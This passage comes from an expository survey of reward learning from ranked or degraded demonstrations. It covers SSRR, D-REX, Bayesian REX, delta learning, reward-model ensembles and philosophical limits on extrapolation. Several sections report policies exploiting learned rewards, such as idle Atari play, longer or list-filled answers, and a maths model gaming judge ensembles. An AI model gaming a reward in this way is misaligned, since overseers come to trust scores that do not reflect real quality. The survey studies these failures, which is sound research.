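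Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR) is a method for recovering the curve without the true reward. It starts with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which jointly trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations and a reward to rate the demonstrations above the policy's runs. SSRR adds noise to this policy, scores the noisy runs with the AIRL reward, and fits a sigmoid to the scores against noise level. It then trains a new reward network so that each run's predicted return matches the sigmoid's value at that run's noise level.

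SSRR therefore learns from numerical targets, which include the sizes of the gaps that a ranking omits. But these sizes come from a reward that AIRL learned by imitation, so they are estimates rather than new evidence about what the operator wants. Like D-REX, SSRR scores only behaviour that ranges from the imitator's to a random policy's. The rover's leftward habit would decline with its speed as noise increases, so the regression could still reward the habit.

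An AIRL reward may be unreliable on noisy runs, because AIRL trains it mainly on behaviour close to the demonstrations. A variant called Noisy-AIRL adds noise to the policy during training to train the reward on more erratic behaviour as well. The next table shows how well each method's learned returns correlated with the true returns when it learned from runs generated in three different ways.

| Robot | Clone: D-REX | Clone: SSRR | AIRL: D-REX | AIRL: SSRR | Noisy-AIRL: D-REX | Noisy-AIRL: SSRR |
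|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.845 | 0.883 | 0.895 | 0.917 | 0.860 | 0.941 |
| Hopper | −0.023 | −0.050 | 0.797 | 0.813 | 0.880 | 0.940 |
| Ant | 0.621 | 0.649 | 0.335 | 0.615 | 0.199 | 0.970 |

The paper's introduction gives different figures for D-REX: 0.854 for HalfCheetah, 0.797 for Hopper and 0.621 for Ant. The HalfCheetah figure is probably 0.845 with two digits swapped. The Hopper figure is for D-REX's loss with AIRL's runs. For the original method with a clone, the results section and the table both report −0.023.

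On Hopper, D-REX and SSRR both fail with the clone's runs and succeed with AIRL's, so the source of the runs matters far more than the loss. On Ant, the loss matters a great deal. When both methods use the Noisy-AIRL runs, D-REX's correlation is 0.199 and SSRR's is 0.970.

SSRR also produced better policies than D-REX, scoring 2,853 versus 1,619 on HalfCheetah, 3,298 versus 1,574 on Hopper, and 3,944 versus 2,185 on Ant. The best demonstrations scored between 1,085 and 1,253. For each method, Chen and colleagues trained policies on whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true reward, which a user without the true reward could not do.

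They also taught a real robot arm a table tennis topspin stroke from five demonstrations. The learned stroke returned the ball 32 per cent faster than the demonstrations did, and the ball's downward acceleration, which comes from gravity as well as spin, was 14 per cent higher. These averages cover only the successful strokes, about three quarters of the total.

### Other ways to make a policy worse

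A year later, in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, the same researchers (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021) raised two problems with using noise to degrade a policy. First, equal amounts of noise can have very different effects, because noise does little harm while the robot is idle and a lot during a critical movement. Second, a random policy is not the worst one. A simulated cheetah that acts at random stays roughly where it is, and one that runs backwards scores lower. A ranking that ends at random behaviour contains no example of competent movement in the wrong direction.

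Their alternative, S3RR, trains several separate AIRL policies and handicaps each by a different amount, using either fewer demonstrations, smaller networks, or a stronger L1 penalty on the policy's weights. The rest of the procedure is the same as in SSRR. The best demonstrations scored 1,246 on HalfCheetah and 1,559 on Ant.

| Source of worse runs | HalfCheetah correlation | HalfCheetah policy | Ant correlation | Ant policy |
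|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer demonstrations | 0.936 | 573 | 0.941 | 956 |
| Smaller networks | 0.977 | 4,968 | 0.816 | 944 |
| Stronger L1 penalty | 0.996 | 8,022 | 0.741 | 952 |
| Added noise (SSRR) | 0.941 | 2,853 | 0.970 | 3,944 |

The L1 penalty worked very well on HalfCheetah, but all three alternatives failed on Ant, where their policies scored below the average demonstration. (The SSRR policies come from the 2020 paper, which used different demonstrations.) Chen and colleagues suggest that the lower correlations may explain the failures. This can't be the whole explanation, because at a correlation of 0.941 the policy failed on Ant but succeeded on HalfCheetah. Another HalfCheetah policy failed at 0.936.

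In the L1 experiment on Ant, the assumed order was wrong. Policies trained with penalties of 1 and 100 performed well, and the one trained with a penalty of 10 acted randomly, but S3RR treated the policy with a penalty of 100 as the worst. Chen and colleagues conclude that no single way of degrading a policy is likely to suit every task.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Imitating the Imperfect* that the assumption that performance declines steadily as noise is added "may not hold in more complex domains", but they did not test D-REX. They add that real demonstrators tend to have particular weaknesses, such as one manoeuvre that they always get wrong, rather than acting at random part of the time. Adding noise does not reproduce this kind of weakness. The clone already has it, and the ranking treats the clone's behaviour as the best.

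Pan and colleagues' own method learns from several demonstrators, each modelled as a different mixture of one good policy and one bad one. In their HalfCheetah data, the good policy scores about 16,000 and the bad one about 4,000, so even the bad one is far from random. A network learns to guess which demonstrator produced each action, and the differences between the mixtures let it separate the two kinds of behaviour. An expert then has to check a few examples to determine which kind is better, and a single one was enough in their tests. D-REX needs no expert because it assumes that the more random behaviour is worse.

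### Weak language models as a ruler

Model size provides another way to rank language models' answers without a judge. Larger models usually write better answers than smaller ones, so a program can mark the larger model's answer as preferred for every prompt. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training on such pairs can improve a model that is already as good as the larger one.

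They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, on about 265,000 pairs. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one without using a separate reward model. The table shows average scores on eleven benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and other skills. Before DPO, the model scored 57.2.

| Preferred answers from | Rejected answers from | 8B model after training |
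|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B (45.8) | Qwen 2.5 0.5B (34.3) | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (55.5) | Llama 3.2 1B (38.7) | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B (57.5) | Qwen 2.5 1.5B (45.8) | 63.4 |
| Much stronger models, chosen by GPT-4o | Lower-scoring answers | 63.0 |

The last row is the original Tülu 3 preference data, for which the GPT-4o labels alone cost about $10,000. The weak pairs did equally well. Part of the gain from Qwen 3B could come from learning from a stronger model, because Qwen 3B scored twice as high as the 8B model on one mathematics test. This is less likely to explain the gain from the Llama pair, because Llama 3B scored 75.7 on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, and the 8B model scored 76.0. Training on the pair raised the 8B model's score to 81.5.

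The closest parallel to D-REX is an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B was trained to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B model from the same family. Although no preferred answer was better than what the 8B model could already write, this training raised its average on eight benchmarks slightly, from 63.9 to 64.3. Training with the preference reversed lowered the average to 63.2.

A simpler experiment shows how far this kind of training can extrapolate. Geng and colleagues started with a 3B model that wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. When they trained it to imitate answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. When they used DPO to train it to prefer three headings to two, it wrote 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. The pairs were equally consistent with preferring exactly three headings, but the model learned to prefer more, much like the rover under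 reward A.

Geng and colleagues explain the benefit with a model in which each classifier is a vector of weights. Its accuracy depends only on the angle between its vector and the true one. If the better teacher's vector is θ₁ and the worse teacher's is θ₂, both scaled to length 1, training moves the student in the direction

θ₁ − θ₂

This direction has a positive component along the true vector whenever the first teacher is more accurate than the second, even if both are worse than the student. It also contains the teachers' errors, but in a space with many dimensions, randomly chosen errors are nearly perpendicular to the student's, so they do little harm at first. Geng and colleagues calculate that for a student that is 80 per cent accurate and teachers that are 70 and 60 per cent accurate, at least 90 per cent of teacher pairs improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

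The guaranteed improvement can be tiny, however, and depends on when training stops. If all the errors in this example are exactly perpendicular, the student can reach at most about 80.2 per cent. If training continues indefinitely, the student ends up aligned with θ₁ − θ₂, which is only about 57 per cent accurate and worse than either teacher. The language models improved by much more than 0.2 points, so the theory does not account for the size of their gains. The theory also assumes randomly chosen teachers, which leaves out the errors that models from the same family may share.

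The direction in the rover example, (2.5, 0.5), has the same form. It is the clone's features minus the random policy's, and it includes the habit as well as the speed. For two language models of different sizes, the direction includes everything that changes with size. Geng and colleagues read through the Qwen pairs and found that the larger model more often got verifiable answers right, gave more detail and reasoned step by step.

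Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, a larger gap between the two models usually helped more, until the preferred answers were about 0.55 points better on a five-point scale and the benefit levelled off. But two pairings made the 8B model worse: those in which the 72B model's answers were preferred to the 32B model's or the 14B model's. During training, the preferred and rejected answers both became less probable. Geng and colleagues suspect that the 8B model was learning to avoid answers better than its own, since even the rejected ones came from much stronger models.

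The larger model can also be the worse one. Qwen 3B is easier to talk into harmful answers than Qwen 1.5B, with average resistance scores of 57.6 and 71.1. Training on this pair lowered the 8B model's resistance from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues think the 8B model learned the difference between the two Qwen models. That probably explains only part of the drop, because resistance also fell to 82.0 with the Llama pair, in which the larger model is more resistant, and to 79.1 with the original Tülu 3 data.

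## What do ensembles and posteriors over rewards favour?

Since many rewards fit the ranking, a designer can keep several of them instead of choosing one. An ensemble does this with separately trained models, and a Bayesian method does it with samples from a *posterior*, a probability distribution over rewards given the ranking. In both cases the policy search still needs one number for each run, so the designer has to choose a rule for combining the candidates' scores, and different rules lead to different extrapolations.

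Suppose the rover's ensemble consists of rewards A (v), B (v − v²/8) and C (v up to 3, then constant).

| Speed (m/s) | A | B | C | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.875 | 3 | 2.63 | 1.875 | 2.48 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.00 | 2 | 2.67 |
| 6 | 6 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.50 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 3.67 | 0 | −1.78 |

A rover that maximises the mean drives at 8 m/s, because A rises more with extra speed than B falls. If it maximises the minimum instead, it drives at 4 m/s, because B is the lowest of the three at every speed and peaks at 4 m/s.

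The last column is a variance penalty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested all three rules on language models and wrote the penalty as

mean of the rewards − λ · variance of the rewards

The rover's best speed is about 5.7 m/s when λ is 0.1 and 4 m/s when λ is 0.5. The ranking contains no information about λ.

### Scales and constants

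These results use the three formulas as written, but the rewards would fit the ranking just as well if B were doubled or A were halved. The designer has to put the rewards on a common scale before combining them, and can do this in more than one way.

| Scaling | Best speed under the mean | Best speed under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 8 | 4 |
| Each reward's maximum set to 1 | 5 | 6 |
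| Equal spread over the three demonstrated speeds | About 6 | Anything from 3 to about 6 |

In the second row, taking the minimum, which is supposed to be the cautious rule, leads to faster driving than taking the mean. Setting each maximum to 1 also means the program must search for that maximum beyond the frontier, where nobody knows whether the reward is right. T-REX divides each network's output by its standard deviation, which is closest to the third row.

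Constants matter too. Adding 10 to B at every speed changes no comparison between runs of equal length, and the mean still chooses 8. But the minimum now follows C, so every speed from 3 to 8 is equally good. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that language reward models have this freedom separately for every prompt, which makes a minimum or a median across models meaningless. Their remedy adds a small multiple of

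(r(better answer) + r(worse answer))²

to the loss of each pair, which pulls every model's scores for the pair towards a common centre of zero. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, go further and recommend calibrating all scores against a shared target on data kept out of training.

### What each rule assumes

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules from a single formula. They imagine an adversary who can shift probability towards the candidates with low rewards but pays a price for each departure from the original distribution. The worst score that the adversary can arrange is

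−η · log( average of exp(−r/η) )

where η sets the price. A very high price leaves the mean, and a price near zero gives the minimum. If the rewards follow a bell curve, the formula reduces to the mean minus the variance divided by 2η, which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2η). They suggest using the strength of the KL penalty on the policy as η, so that λ needs no separate tuning. That is convenient, but it ties doubt about the reward to a setting that controls how far the policy moves from its reference.

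The three candidate rewards are not normally distributed, so the variance penalty differs from the exact formula. At 8 m/s with η = 1, the exact formula gives the rover 1.05, while the variance penalty gives −1.78. This is lower than the rover's score under any of the three candidates, because A's high score and B's low one both increase the variance, and so the penalty. The variance estimate is also unreliable in small ensembles. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five members it is typically off by about 71 per cent.

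Another option is a lower quantile, such as the 5th percentile, which is the score that 95 per cent of the candidates reach or exceed. It ignores a few extreme candidates, but it needs a probability for every one. Suppose a fourth reward equals A up to 3 m/s and drops to zero above it, and A, B and C share the remaining probability equally. If the fourth reward has a probability of 4 per cent, the 5th percentile follows B and the best speed is 4 m/s. At 6 per cent, the 5th percentile is zero at every speed above 3 m/s, and the rover stays at the frontier. The fourth reward and A agree on every demonstrated run, so their relative probability depends on the designer's prior and the ranking can't change it.

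### Bayesian REX step by step

Bayesian REX uses a posterior over rewards and a 5th percentile. It first trains a network to turn each game screen into 64 features. Brown and colleagues trained this network on several tasks at once: inferring which action led from one screen to the next, predicting the features of the next screen, estimating how many steps separate two screens, reconstructing the screen, and reproducing the ranking. They then froze the network and learned only the 64 weights of the linear reward.

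Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) samples from the posterior by taking a long random walk through the possible weights. The walk starts at random weights. At each step, the program nudges the weights, rescales them to length 1, and calculates the Bradley–Terry likelihood of the 66 comparisons. It accepts the new weights if they are more probable than the old ones, and otherwise accepts them with a probability equal to the new weights' probability divided by the old weights'. In the long run, the walk visits each region of weights in proportion to its posterior probability. Because the program can add up each run's features once and reuse the totals, 100,000 steps took about five minutes on a laptop.

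To judge a policy, Brown and colleagues averaged its feature counts over 100 games and multiplied the averages by each sampled w. This gives a distribution of predicted returns, and they took its mean and its 5th percentile, which they call a high-confidence lower bound.

A strict ranking of twelve runs leaves at least 53 of the 64 directions free. The likelihood is flat in those directions, so the samples there spread out according to the prior. The prior treats all directions alike, except that it rules out rewards that give the worst demonstration a negative return. If a policy's feature counts differ from those of the demonstrations in the free directions, its predicted returns will therefore vary widely across the samples, and more so in longer games because feature counts are sums. So the lower bound should tend to be low for unfamiliar behaviour, good or bad, especially if it goes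 on for a long time.

### Three games and three outcomes

Brown and colleagues used the bound to evaluate partly trained policies and a *no-op* policy, which never does anything. Doing nothing is a useful test because it can prolong some games until the emulator stops them.

| Game | Policy | Predicted mean | Lower bound | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Best partly trained | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 |
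| Beam Rider | No-op | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout | Best partly trained | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
| Breakout | Optimised for the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401.0 |
| Breakout | No-op | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Seaquest | Fully idle (no-op) | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 |
| Seaquest | Best partly trained | 55.8 | 25.3 | 887.6 |

In Beam Rider, the lower bound correctly ranked the no-op policy below every partly trained policy, whereas the mean ranked it above them all. The mean was high mostly because the no-op policy's games lasted 99,994 steps, compared with 2,965 for the best partly trained policy. Its predicted reward per step was only about a nineteenth of that policy's. Its predicted return varied widely across the samples, so its lower bound was far below the weakest partly trained policy's 7.9.

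In Breakout, the same caution would have ruled out the best policy, which scored 401. Its lower bound was −370.2, worse than the bound for never releasing the ball, probably because no demonstration had reached the top layers of bricks. The policy with the highest lower bound scored 41. The 5th percentile penalises behaviour that the ranking barely constrains, so it can penalise real improvement beyond the frontier as well as exploits.

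The Seaquest result is more worrying because even the lower bound was higher for the no-op policy, at 842.5 against 25.3. Nearly all the samples must have given a small positive reward for each idle step, so looking at the pessimistic end of the distribution did not help.

Even a favourable bound can be misleading for a policy optimised for a reward from the posterior. In a Beam Rider test limited to 2,000 steps, such a policy scored 649, while one trained on the true reward scored 2,135. But the first policy had a higher predicted mean (68.1 against 36.7) and a higher lower bound (38.1 against 19.5). Presumably, it had learned behaviour to which most of the sampled rewards assigned too high a value.

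Length also distorted the evaluation of human players in Space Invaders. A player who hid behind a barrier without shooting scored nothing in 938 steps but had a lower bound of 39.0. Another, who shot only the aliens in two columns, scored 315 in 728 steps but had a lower bound of 25.9. When Brown and colleagues compared only the first 600 steps, the player who shot aliens had the slightly higher bound (15.0 against 13.8).

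### The features decide where the posterior is cautious

An earlier version of the method gave the opposite result on Breakout. In *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, Brown and Niekum (2019) took 65 features from an existing T-REX network, which had learned only from the ranking. The policy optimised for the most probable reward scored 420. Its lower bound of 75.7 was the highest of any they tested, compared with −134.9 for the no-op policy, so a designer using this version would have chosen the right policy.

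The features are the most likely reason for the reversal, but other things changed too. The 2019 version fixed the sum of the absolute weights instead of the length of the weight vector, and its no-op games ran for 99,994 steps instead of 7,000. It also did worse in Beam Rider, where the policy trained on the posterior's mean reward scored 879, below the best demonstration's 1,332. The 2020 version's policy scored 5,505. Brown and Niekum suspected that features trained only on the ranking fit it too closely. In both versions, the posterior covers only rewards that are weighted sums of its features, so its lower bound doesn't account for rewards that depend on something the network failed to encode. Brown and colleagues list good features among the assumptions behind their bounds, along with accurate rankings and a random walk that has run long enough.

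### Five networks and dropout on the same games

Brown and colleagues compared their posterior with two substitutes that need less computation. One was an ensemble of five T-REX networks, trained from different starting weights on different snippets of the same twelve runs. The other was Monte Carlo dropout, which trains one network while randomly switching off half of the weights in its last layer, then makes predictions with 50 random selections of those weights. The table shows the scores of policies trained on each reward.

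| Game | Best demonstration | Posterior mean | Most probable reward | Five networks | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,504.7 | 5,870.3 | 5,925.0 | 7,243.1 |
| Breakout | 32 | 390.7 | 393.1 | 253.7 | 52.6 |
| Enduro | 84 | 487.7 | 135.0 | 281.5 | 111.8 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 734.7 | 606.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,118.8 | 961.3 | 1,164.8 | 387.5 |

(The paper's appendix swaps the two Bayesian columns. Its separate evaluations of the policies mostly match the order given here.)

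No method did best in every game. Averaging over the posterior helped a lot in Enduro but hardly at all in Breakout. Surprisingly, the ensemble's average prediction ranked the no-op policy below the weakest partly trained policy in all five games, so it detected the Seaquest exploit that the posterior missed. But in Breakout, the ensemble also ranked the policy that scored 401 far below one that scored 2.

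Both results could come from T-REX's equal-length snippets, which leave the constant reward per step undetermined. If that constant were negative, long games would get low predicted returns, and both the no-op games and the good Breakout games were long. The Bayesian and dropout versions compared whole runs. Better players usually lasted longer in these, which pushes the reward per step upwards. Dropout's lower bound ranked the no-op policy above every partly trained one in Breakout, Enduro and Seaquest. The ensemble's success with idle policies may therefore come more from an arbitrary constant than from a good estimate of uncertainty.

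### Why separately trained models can agree and be wrong

An ensemble containing A, B and C is unusually diverse. Suppose the designer instead trains five ReLU networks on the rover's three runs, changing only the random seed. All five reproduce a reward of 3 at 3 m/s and continue in a straight line, with slopes between 0.8 and 1.2. At 8 m/s they predict between 7 and 9. The minimum, 7, is still well above 3, so even the most cautious rule sends the rover to 8 m/s. Because the networks share an architecture, none of them levels off like C or turns down like B, and their small disagreement reflects only uncertainty about the slope, not about the shape.

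Afrin and Shihab separate these two kinds of error. If J models have errors of equal variance σ² and an average correlation ρ, the error of their mean has a variance of

σ² · ( 1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J )

In an ensemble of J models, independent errors (ρ = 0) shrink in proportion to 1/J, while identical errors (ρ = 1) don't shrink at all. The ensemble is equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models. In one of their tests, four language reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. This implies a ρ of roughly 0.56, at which even an infinitely large ensemble would be equivalent to only 1.8. The estimate probably understates the benefit of the ensemble, because they used another learned model as the standard of quality, and random errors in that standard look like an error that all four models share.

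They also prove that the models' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. If the true reward were higher by any quantity h, such as a bonus for bright headlights, and every model's error were lower by h, the scores would not change. Disagreement between the models measures only the part of their errors that differs. To detect the shared part, the designer needs outside evidence or further assumptions.

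### Ensembles of language reward models

The first experiments on language models were encouraging. Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the "gold" judge and trained five smaller ones, with 44 million parameters each, on its preferences. The five had the same pretraining and data but differed in the random initialisation of the output layer and the order of the examples. To optimise the learned reward, they sampled up to 12,500 answers per prompt from a language model and kept the one with the highest score.

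The ensembles improved the gold score by about 30 per cent over the average result from a single reward model, and by about 75 per cent when a quarter of the preference labels were flipped. With clean labels, none of the three combination rules (mean, minimum and variance penalty) showed *overoptimisation*, in which the learned score keeps rising while the gold score falls. With noisy labels, only the mean did.

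With PPO, taking the minimum of the ensemble's rewards or penalising their variance reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. With noisy labels, the spread between the five models' rewards grew about 2.5-fold during PPO when the policy maximised their mean, but only by about 20 per cent with the variance penalty. A policy that maximises the mean moves towards answers that some of the models overrate, and the variance penalty seems to work by discouraging this.

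Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when used to select the best of 16 answers, two models with different pretraining selected different answers more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more often, and they scored each other's top-ranked answers too highly.

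Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained with different seeds. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, summaries selected by a single reward model beat those of the starting model 85.3 per cent of the time. This rose to 87.3 per cent for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed, and to 90 per cent for one whose members differed in pretraining seed. Averaging the members' rewards was usually the best way to combine them, or close to it, and taking the minimum generally did worse.

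But the members of every ensemble shared weaknesses. After reinforcement learning on the average of five differently pretrained models, about half of a helpful assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data. Summaries doubled in length, but when the goal was factual accuracy they became shorter and left out numbers. The individual models mostly favoured the same changes, so combining them did not help. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members can extrapolate in the same wrong way.

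The two studies differ partly because of how they define the ground truth. Coste and colleagues' gold judge was itself a learned reward model. If it scored long answers higher, long answers were correct by definition, and an ensemble with the same bias could not be marked wrong for it. Eisenstein and colleagues found a milder version of this effect. A judge trained on the same preferences as the ensemble detected less reward hacking than a language model not trained on them.

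### Making the members differ

Using different seeds is the easiest way to vary the members of an ensemble. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several others that recent work has tried. Some designers attach several linear output layers to one shared network. Others train a separate low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights inside the network, for each member. The adapters need more resources, but they protected better against reward hacking in a comparison that the review cites. This is plausible because members that share a network and differ only in their output layers can only reweight the same features.

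*RewardUQ* (2026) compares ensembles of small output networks with Bayesian alternatives. Its ensembles include a penalty that pulls each member towards its own random starting weights. The data overcome this pull where the preferences determine the reward, but elsewhere each member stays near its starting point, so the random starts act as a prior and the members remain different. The choice of uncertainty method mattered less than the size of the base model and whether it had already been tuned for reward modelling. Since reward models inherit preferences from their base model, the choice of base model also affects which errors all the members share.

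Much of this work measures uncertainty on data that resemble the training set. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains a model to predict quantiles of the reward and sets aside 20 per cent of the training data to calibrate them. It then checks whether predictions are more accurate on the half of the test examples with the lowest estimated uncertainty. A method can pass that check and still be overconfident about answers that only an optimised policy would write.

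Ensembles drawn from different model families can also fail. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve mathematics problems by maximising the average approval of four models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, which judged the solutions without any training on preferences. Accuracy rose at first, then fell with longer training while the average approval kept rising. One of the four judges was the model being trained, which may have made the ensemble easier to exploit.

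There are still theoretical reasons to average. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a learned reward is close enough to the true one on the original model's answers, the gains from optimising it carry over to the true reward. It also derives how fast an ensemble's average converges. Averaging can bring the learned reward closer only by cancelling errors that differ between members. Afrin and Shihab tested ensembles in practice by having five reward models choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The mean picked a correct answer for 10.0 per cent of the problems, the minimum and the variance-based rules for 10.8 per cent, and the best single model for 7.5 per cent. The differences between the ensemble rules were well within the noise. About 37 per cent of the problems had a correct answer among the 32, so all the rules missed most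 of the possible gain.

### Asking about the cases in dispute

Disagreement can also guide the search for new evidence. Under A, 8 m/s is better than 4 m/s, under B it is worse, and under C the two are equal. If the operator watches both runs and prefers the slower one, only B fits, and if they prefer the faster one, only A does. But the comparison requires driving the rover at 8 m/s, which may be risky.

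Brown and colleagues did something similar in Breakout. They added one game by the policy that scored 401, ranked above the twelve demonstrations, and one no-op game, ranked below them, then reran the MCMC. The good policy's lower bound rose from −370.2 to 289.1, and the no-op policy's fell from 1.0 to −13.5. No cautious reading of the original ranking could have changed the posterior this way. In Seaquest, adding one 3,000-step segment of idleness, ranked last, lowered the no-op policy's bound from 842.5 to −578.2.

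However, disagreement among the samples would not have singled out the Seaquest game. Even the 5th percentile favoured the no-op policy there, so the samples largely agreed, and a program that queries only disputed cases would have had little reason to query this one. Brown and colleagues included it because they already suspected that doing nothing might exploit the reward. Disagreement would also miss the problem with the five straight-line rover networks, since all of them rate 8 m/s above 3 m/s.

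This may explain why Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that, for language models, choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement was no better than choosing them at random, and that the estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to the actual error. Eisenstein and colleagues note that Gleave and Irving suspected the cause was that all the ensemble members shared a single pretrained model. Active selection did work in the small grid world with the glass of water, where networks trained from different random starts learned different goals and therefore disagreed.

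## What could justify trusting a reward beyond the best demonstration?

An operator can find out whether 8 m/s is better than 3 m/s by driving the rover at 8 m/s and judging the result. Trusting an extrapolation means acting on an answer before anyone has done this. A ranking that stops at 3 m/s doesn't show whether 8 m/s is better, so the extrapolation needs another justification. Philosophers and learning theorists have given good reasons to doubt that simplicity is enough, although it is the obvious candidate, since a reward that keeps rising with speed looks simpler than one that drops at 3 m/s for no visible reason.

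### Goodman's riddle for "better"

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman defined an object as *grue* if someone examines it before a fixed time t and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald that people examine before t is green, and therefore also grue. This evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two imply different colors for emeralds that people first examine after t.

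Grue looks artificial because its definition mentions a time t. Goodman answered that this depends on the starting vocabulary. A speaker who grew up with grue and its partner *bleen* (blue if observed before t, green otherwise) would have to mention t to define green.

The same construction works for the rover. Suppose it has eight speed settings, from 1 to 8 m/s, and define a quantity g that equals the speed v up to 3 m/s and 12 − v from 4 m/s upwards. Someone who starts from g can define speed in the same way, as g up to 3 and 12 − g above. In the three ranked runs, v and g are equal. A linear reward with one feature and one positive weight is highest at 8 m/s if the feature is v, but at 4 m/s, where g is 8, if the feature is g.

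Goodman's riddle is an argument rather than a theorem. It shows that fit to the data and logical form can't pick out the right generalisation, because a change of vocabulary reverses which hypothesis looks simple and which looks odd. A ranking doesn't weaken this argument. One comparison of 4 m/s with 8 m/s would distinguish v from g, but as long as some speeds remain unranked, someone can define another quantity that differs from v only at those speeds.

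### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and others proved a similar point mathematically. Their *no-free-lunch* theorems show that any two learning methods have the same average accuracy on cases outside their data if every possible target counts equally.

For the rover, this means treating every ordering of the eight speeds as equally likely and keeping those that put 3 above 2 above 1. Speed 8 is better than 7 in half of the remaining orderings. Any given unranked speed is better than 3 in only a quarter of them, because it is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth when compared with 1, 2 and 3. Switching from 3 to any one unranked speed would therefore probably make things worse, even though at least one of the five is better than 3 in five eighths of the orderings.

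The ranking carries some information here, but it favours staying at the best demonstration, and more strongly as the ranking gets longer. After twelve ranked runs, a new run has a 1/13 probability of beating the best of them. The ranking gives no reason to prefer one unranked speed to another.

The weak point is the premise that all orderings are equally likely. If they were, the value of 8 m/s would be no more closely related to the value of 7 m/s than to that of 1 m/s, and hardly any real task is like that. The theorems prove that a method must assume something about its targets to beat guesswork, but some assumptions may still be better than others.

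### Simplicity and irrational people

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a program cannot infer what people want from what they do just by assuming, as is usual, that simpler explanations are more probable. Armstrong and Mindermann split a person's behaviour into a reward R and a *planner* p, which covers everything that turns goals into actions, including biases and mistakes. A pair fits if applying p to R yields the observed policy. They assume the program knows this policy perfectly.

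Without further assumptions, any reward fits any observed policy, because the planner might ignore its reward and always output that policy. An earlier theorem shows that whatever policy a robot then follows, its loss under some reward is at least half the largest possible loss.

Adding a preference for simplicity doesn't repair this. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that writes it out. Suppose that a driver always drives at 3 m/s. These pairs all fit:

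| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Always drives at 3 m/s, whatever the reward | Zero everywhere |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the driver does, 0 otherwise |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the driver does, 0 otherwise |
| Wants speed but is too timid to go above 3 m/s | Reward A |

A few short operations are enough to build each of the first three pairs from the policy. Every pair that fits also determines the policy, so none of them can be much simpler than the policy. The three degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward adds only a few more symbols, so a person's true reward and its opposite are about equally simple. These results hold for any programming language that can express the operations briefly, though someone could rig a language to avoid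 them.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. They point out that a full account of a person has to include the size of every bias. For example, irrelevant digits can influence how much people will pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also cite the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality, which they call indicative but not a proof.

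A program that extrapolates beyond a demonstrator has to assume the demonstrator fell short. The driving alone can't show whether this driver likes 3 m/s or is too timid to go faster.

A ranking by a separate judge helps a great deal because it doesn't depend on the driver's planner. It still depends on the judge's planner, and a judge who always prefers the worse run would produce the same order from the opposite reward. A designer who reads "ranked higher" as "better" is making what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, one about rationality or reward that observation can't supply. This assumption is easy to accept, and it rules out both the zero reward and the reversed reward. D-REX similarly assumes that the demonstrator is better than random play, but neither assumption concerns the value of 8 m/s.

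### The guarantee in the D-REX paper

Brown and colleagues give a condition under which a policy trained on a learned reward is certain to beat the demonstrator. Suppose the learned reward is w · φ(s), with absolute weights that add up to at most 1, and the true reward differs from it by an error ε(s) in each state. Theorem 1 guarantees success if

J(optimal policy) − J(demonstrations) > ε_Φ + 2 · max|ε(s)| / (1 − γ)

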